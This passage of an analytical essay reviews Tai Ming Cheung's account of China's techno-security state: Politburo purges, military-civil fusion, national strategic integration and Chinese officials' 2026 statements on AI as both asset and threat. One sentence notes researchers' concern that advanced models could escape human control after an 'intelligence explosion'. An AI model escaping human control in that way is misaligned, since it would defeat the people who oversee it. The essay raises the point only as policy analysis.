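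The other two have survived so far. Zhang Guoqing, once general manager of the arms maker Norinco, is a vice premier, according to Greitens, and CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026) reports that he also became Party secretary of Shanghai on 7 December. Cheung mistakenly lists him as Party secretary of Guangdong. Yuan Jiajun, another veteran of the space sector, is Party secretary of Chongqing. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, mentions rumours in November that investigators would target him next, but a Chongqing news report on the Phoenix site (2026) says he toured companies and heard residents' complaints on 30 November.

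So two of the four have fallen, compared with two of the other 20 Politburo members (General He Weidong and Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary, whom the Party put under investigation on 24 November). A defence-industry career may have become dangerous, since the sector handles huge contracts in secret. Cheung notes that Jin Zhuanglong, a defence-industry veteran who became industry minister in 2022, lost that job at the end of 2024, reportedly over suspected corruption. But four people are too few to tell, and the charges against Ma and Zhang have little in common beyond bribery. Cheung shows that the four had similar careers, but not that they ever acted together, which the word "faction" implies.

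The purges reveal more about Xi's method. He first targeted men who had risen under his predecessors, but Zhang Youxia was his own choice. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally. In 2022 Xi kept him on past the usual retirement age. The military's newspaper declared that the expulsions had removed a political danger, according to PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). If the charge of disloyalty is true, China's most senior soldier was disloyal even after a decade of discipline campaigns and personal selection. If it is false, Xi removed an experienced commander for some other reason. Either way, he clearly controls the army, but it is hard to see how the army became better at its job.

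The damage goes well beyond the Politburo. According to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members attended the October meeting, compared with the 205 elected at the 2022 congress. Deaths and illness account for some of the absences, but the meeting mainly dealt with a resolution on Party discipline, 14 years after Xi began his campaign.

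### After Xi

Xi chairs the national security, military and cyberspace commissions, which Cheung regards as the three most important bodies in the system. Cheung warns about personal rule, citing Deng Xiaoping, who in 1980 blamed many of the Mao era's failures on concentrated power, patriarchal leadership and jobs for life.

Schwarck is more confident about what would outlast Xi. He expects state security to remain a powerful interest group because centralisation has given it staff, money and authority that it will want to keep. This is plausible for a single ministry, but it leaves open who would settle disputes between that ministry, the police and the army. Settling those disputes is the part of the system that most depends on Xi himself.

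In 2020 Cheung had "serious doubts" that the arrangement could last without Xi. He thought Xi's deputies on the national security and military commissions lacked the standing to replace him for more than a short time. Xi has since purged both generals who served as his deputies on the military commission after the 2022 congress.

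## How did technology and AI become security matters?

Technology was one of the eleven security fields Xi named in 2014, but policy was slower to treat it as a security matter. In his 2025 report, Cheung writes that Xi's first-term plans for science assumed China would remain in a peaceful, globalised world and keep its access to foreign know-how. That assumption seems odd for a leader who had just said that China faced the most complicated conditions in its history. It makes more sense if Xi's early fears were mainly about politics at home, such as the loyalty of his generals, because those fears would not have stopped him from expecting to buy American chips.

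### The five parts of the techno-security state

Cheung calls the result a techno-security state. He defines it as a regime centred on innovation that seeks as much security as it can get, and builds up its technology, armed forces and security agencies to meet very broad security needs. He attributes those needs to leaders who see greater threats and to powerful groups at home that favour security. His 2022 brief lists five parts of such a state.

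| Part | Aim | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| National security state | Join internal and external security, and control information | Comprehensive concept, 2014 |
| Innovation-driven development | Base growth on technology, in step with military and security goals | Targets for 2020 and 2030, the second later moved to 2035 |
| Military strengthening | Catch up with the best armed forces, then overtake America's | Modernisation "basically" complete by 2035, world leadership by 2050 |
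| Military-civil fusion | Make one economy serve civilian and military needs | National priority in 2015, a commission under Xi in 2017, a strategy in 2018 |
| Economic securitization | Protect key industries, resources and supply chains from foreign disruption | Late 2010s onwards |

In the brief, the national security state is only one part of the system, a fairly narrow one that deals mostly with internal security and the control of information. In 2020 Cheung had used the same name for the whole system. *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, a chapter from the same year as the brief, lists only four parts and leaves out economic securitization. The parts also overlap, since military-civil fusion is largely a means to military strength. They are best read as a list of Xi's main strategies, with the economic one added last.

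### From ZTE to "extreme thinking"

In the spring of 2018 the US government cut off the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE from its American suppliers. Cheung calls these sanctions "crippling" and "a major wake-up call for Beijing". They showed that a foreign government could stop one of China's leading technology companies by withholding parts that China could not make. The same year Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper close to the science ministry, ran a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that other countries controlled, including semiconductors, the lithography machines that print them, heavy gas turbines and computer operating systems.

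Cheung denies that any single shock caused Xi's original turn to security, but he comes close to saying that the 2018 sanctions on ZTE caused the turn in economic policy. A shock is easier to argue for here than in 2013, because outsiders could see the threat and its effects. But the sanctions cannot have started the drive for self-reliance. In 2015, Xi had already made military-civil fusion a national priority, and that year's industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed at secure and self-reliant manufacturing. The sanctions more likely made a long-term ambition urgent.

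The broader response was "dual circulation", an idea Xi raised in April 2020. It treats the domestic economy and foreign trade as two circuits, and aims to make the domestic economy strong enough to keep running if outsiders interrupt trade. Xi also called for supply chains that were "independently controllable, secure and reliable". Cheung writes that protectionists and techno-nationalists "undoubtedly" welcomed dual circulation, but he gives no evidence that they lobbied for it, so the domestic half of his definition has little support.

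The official formula for the relationship between security and development also changed. In December 2015 Xi had said that security guarantees development and that development is "the goal of security". At a Party meeting in October 2020, security became "the prerequisite for development" and development became "the guarantee of security". Growth was now a means to security rather than its purpose. The new formula came with a programme for supply chains, food, energy and finance, which is better evidence of changed priorities than a slogan alone. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze its foreign reserves and shut Russian banks out of international finance, showing the kind of threat the programme was meant to address. Chinese analysts urged their government to prepare for the same treatment.

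In May 2023 Xi told the Central National Security Commission that security officials "must adhere" to "extreme thinking". He did not explain the phrase, but it plainly meant planning for the worst. The official account of the meeting also called for better security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence, which Cheung leaves out when he discusses the meeting. Xi used the phrase, or the related "extreme scenarios", several more times that summer and autumn, then dropped it for reasons Cheung does not give. The thinking behind Chinese technology policy in the mid-2020s, as Cheung summarises it, is still bleak: globalisation is going into reverse, regional war is a real possibility, and China's access to Western science is ending permanently.

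### National strategic integration

Military-civil fusion had meanwhile become a diplomatic problem. The Chinese government had promoted it with policy documents and trade fairs, and Western governments concluded that any Chinese company might be working for the army. Cheung (2023) writes in *National Strategic Integration* that the authorities censored the term in 2019 but kept the policy. Its successor is officially called "integrated national strategic systems and capabilities", which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration.

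The newer idea, integration, is broader than fusion, which joined the civilian and defence economies. It is meant to pool strategic resources across central and provincial government, state and private companies, and civilian and military bodies. Xi first used the term in 2017. Cheung searched four major news outlets and the defence ministry's website and found fewer than 20 mentions a year on average up to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The jump followed a March 2023 speech in which Xi set out priorities for military delegates to the legislature. These priorities included joint work on scientific breakthroughs, a stronger defence industry, larger strategic reserves and support for the army's goals for 2027.

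It is hard to tell how much of this exists outside speeches. No major policy document has appeared, which Cheung attributes to secrecy rather than to the policy failing to catch on. He has a good reason, since Chinese officials had learned from military-civil fusion that publicity could hurt them. But a stalled policy would also produce few documents. His best evidence that the policy is real is that officers were discussing its uses. One from the missile force said it would help his service prepare for combat. The general commanding China's western theatre tied it to lessons from Ukraine, where he saw military, financial, technological and cyber warfare as intertwined.

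The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party set up in March 2023, is probably one of the two bodies in charge of the policy. It replaced four government groups and put civilian science under direct Party leadership. Cheung compares it to the 1962 Party commission that oversaw the nuclear weapons programme. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, is a former materials scientist who served for years as Xi's chief of staff. The science ministry, which had only 364 staff positions of its own before the reform, acts as the commission's office.

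This centralisation was only partial. A separate group under the Central Military Commission still oversees defence research, and the military-civil fusion commission oversees dual-use technology, so three bodies must coordinate a policy meant to remove the boundaries between their fields.

### The 2025 model

Cheung's 2025 report combines these elements in what he calls the Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Innovation model. The model's first version dates from the 1950s, when China was poor and could afford only a few projects. Party leaders chose nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, and moved people and money to them by command. Most Chinese science at the time copied foreign designs, but scientists in these programmes had to develop their own because no one would sell them the technology.

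In the second version, which is Xi's, Cheung replaces selectivity with strength as the first feature because China can now pay for many projects at once. The command structure remains, and mobilization now draws on markets as well as the state budget. The biggest change is the emphasis on original innovation. For decades China had advanced mostly by absorbing and improving foreign technology, which works only while that technology remains available.

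China spent 2.6 per cent of its economic output on research and development in 2023, close to the 2.7 per cent average for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, but well below America's 3.45 per cent. It built 33 large scientific facilities between 1960 and 2010, and Cheung expected the total to pass 70 by the end of 2025, though he reports that only a handful of these are world-class.

Cheung's most striking sign of progress is that when Chinese media reviewed a list of 35 chokepoint technologies in 2023, they counted only 14 that foreigners still controlled. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count comes from media in a country where self-reliance is official policy, and it gives high-strength steel the same weight as lithography machines. A better guide is a comparison by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which Cheung also cites. In 2019 it found China behind the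 world's leaders in 15 of 26 industrial sectors. The five furthest behind included integrated circuits, operating systems and industrial software. (Cheung translates their gap as "significant", but the Chinese term means "huge".) A later assessment forecast that many of the other ten would reach the front rank by 2030, but none of those five. China has been closing the easier gaps first, and chips, which matter most for AI, are among the hardest.

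Turning research into products is another weakness. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China’s Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023), Cheung said that Chinese defence specialists estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of their research reaches production, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in advanced industrial countries. He questioned the basis of these figures but considered the problem one of the system's main weaknesses.

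### What Cheung says about AI

Cheung says little about AI and treats it as something China wants. In his 2023 brief, he mentions it twice while explaining Xi's priorities, once in a list of subjects for new national laboratories and once in a list of emerging technologies with quantum information and neuroscience. Both lists come from the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 rather than from Xi's speech.

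In the 2025 report, Cheung names semiconductors, AI and quantum information as "some of the most obvious technologies" for national strategic integration. He also reports Chinese analysts' view that AI needs large teams from many fields, unlike older technologies that a single institute could develop. In his conclusion, he lists nuclear fusion, quantum technology, hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing as areas where China is beginning to catch up with the United States. He does not include AI, which is surprising in a report from late 2025.

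In his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Tai Ming Cheung discusses AI as a military technology. Chinese planners expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI and related technologies play a central role, and are therefore placing more emphasis on autonomous and uncrewed weapons. The Chinese plan he describes also calls for joint civilian and military development of AI.

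Cheung does not discuss AI as a hazard in any of these works, either to the Party's control of information or to people in general. His framework could include the first danger, because it treats information control as part of the national security state. But he discusses AI only in relation to innovation and military power, so he does not consider what happens when a technology the state wants everywhere also makes its citizens harder to control.

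### AI as asset and threat

On 15 April 2026, twelve years to the day after Xi presented the comprehensive concept, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that he described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry. This is close to Cheung's account of AI as a source of strength that China must not leave to others.

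Chen's second article, published in September in the journal of China's internet regulator, covers both the benefits and the risks of AI. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen starts with the benefits. He describes AI as a strategic industry in which innovation is to be the main driving force and security the "baseline requirement". The government's 2025 "AI Plus" programme aims to spread the technology through factories, schools, hospitals and public services, including public safety and law enforcement.

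Chen then lists six risks. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that the first is a direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Chen warns that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. The list follows the familiar order of priorities, with the Party's hold on power first. Chen also names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, though he does not say that anyone has used them against China.

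*Head of Chinese intelligence warns of AI risks* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that AI can help foreign intelligence services gather and sift state data, trade secrets and personal information. It also reports a complaint that countries ahead in AI may cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise standards, which echoed Xi's objection in July to stretching the concept of national security. The complaint is understandable from Chinese officials after ZTE, but awkward because their own government defines security so broadly, listing twenty fields "and many other fields".

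Chen wants to quickly build a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A security minister has an interest in finding threats that call for more security work, so his article alone would not show that the leadership shares his worries. In another Qiushi article, published in May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute for information technology, relayed Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. A July commentary in Qiushi, under the pen name Wen Ping (2026), had a title that translates as "Let technology always remain a human tool".

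The dangers in Chen's article come mostly from enemies who misuse AI or withhold it, and a stronger Chinese AI industry is a reasonable answer to those. Many AI researchers also worry that advanced models could escape human control, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself. A stronger industry would not protect China from that danger, because a Chinese model could escape as easily as an American one. If the leadership took this danger seriously, the techno-security state would have a reason to slow the kind of innovation it exists to promote.

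### Does a central plan explain China's AI?

The main objection to applying Cheung's model to AI is that he writes mostly about Party commissions, plans and state-owned companies, while much of China's AI comes from private firms. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) write in *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that the government intends to keep heavy and security-sensitive industries for state companies and leave fast-moving fields, including AI, electric cars, biotechnology and drones, to private ones. It steers the private firms with incentives, official designations, Party organisations inside companies and small state shareholdings known as "golden shares".

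They also warn that centralisation may suppress the local experiments that produced many of China's earlier gains. Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government purchasing have levelled off or fallen since about 2022, and the state increasingly gives firms and banks orders instead of money. Companies respond by presenting themselves as strategic to get resources, which sometimes hurts their commercial performance. A plan might therefore seem to be working because companies have learned to describe their business in its terms.

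Christian Curriden, a RAND analyst who testified alongside Cheung at the 2023 hearing of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, contrasted China's missiles with its drones. Missiles came from the top down, after leaders decided decades ago that they needed them and kept paying for them. With drones, private companies made attractive products first and the army then tried to adopt them. Cheung's model, which grew out of the nuclear and missile programmes, fits missiles much better than drones, and AI looks more like drones.

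Cheung has a partial answer. In 2022 he called China's innovation strategy "state-directed but market-supported" and described plans for a more decentralised system with companies at its centre. He also warned that crackdowns on big technology firms could disrupt the whole project. In 2025 he described Chinese science as sprawling and compartmentalised, with scores of competing ministries and agencies. He treats the new commissions as attempts to fix this fragmentation, not as proof that it has gone, and he doesn't claim that the centre runs everything. DiPippo and colleagues also support his larger claim, finding that under Xi the aims of industrial policy moved from growth and catching up to security, self-reliance and technological leadership.

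The phrase "state-directed but market-supported" could describe almost any mixture of government and business. It gives little indication of who prevails when a company's interests conflict with the state's, which is where state direction would show. Cheung is more precise about China's innovation consortia, which are alliances of companies, universities and institutes. About two dozen operate at the national level. State agencies set up most of these, and state-owned companies lead them. Thousands more exist in the provinces, where most formed from the bottom up for commercial reasons. The fields he lists for the national consortia include industrial software and computing-power networks, which AI developers need, but not AI models. On this evidence, his model explains China's drive for chips and computing power better than it explains the companies that train AI models.
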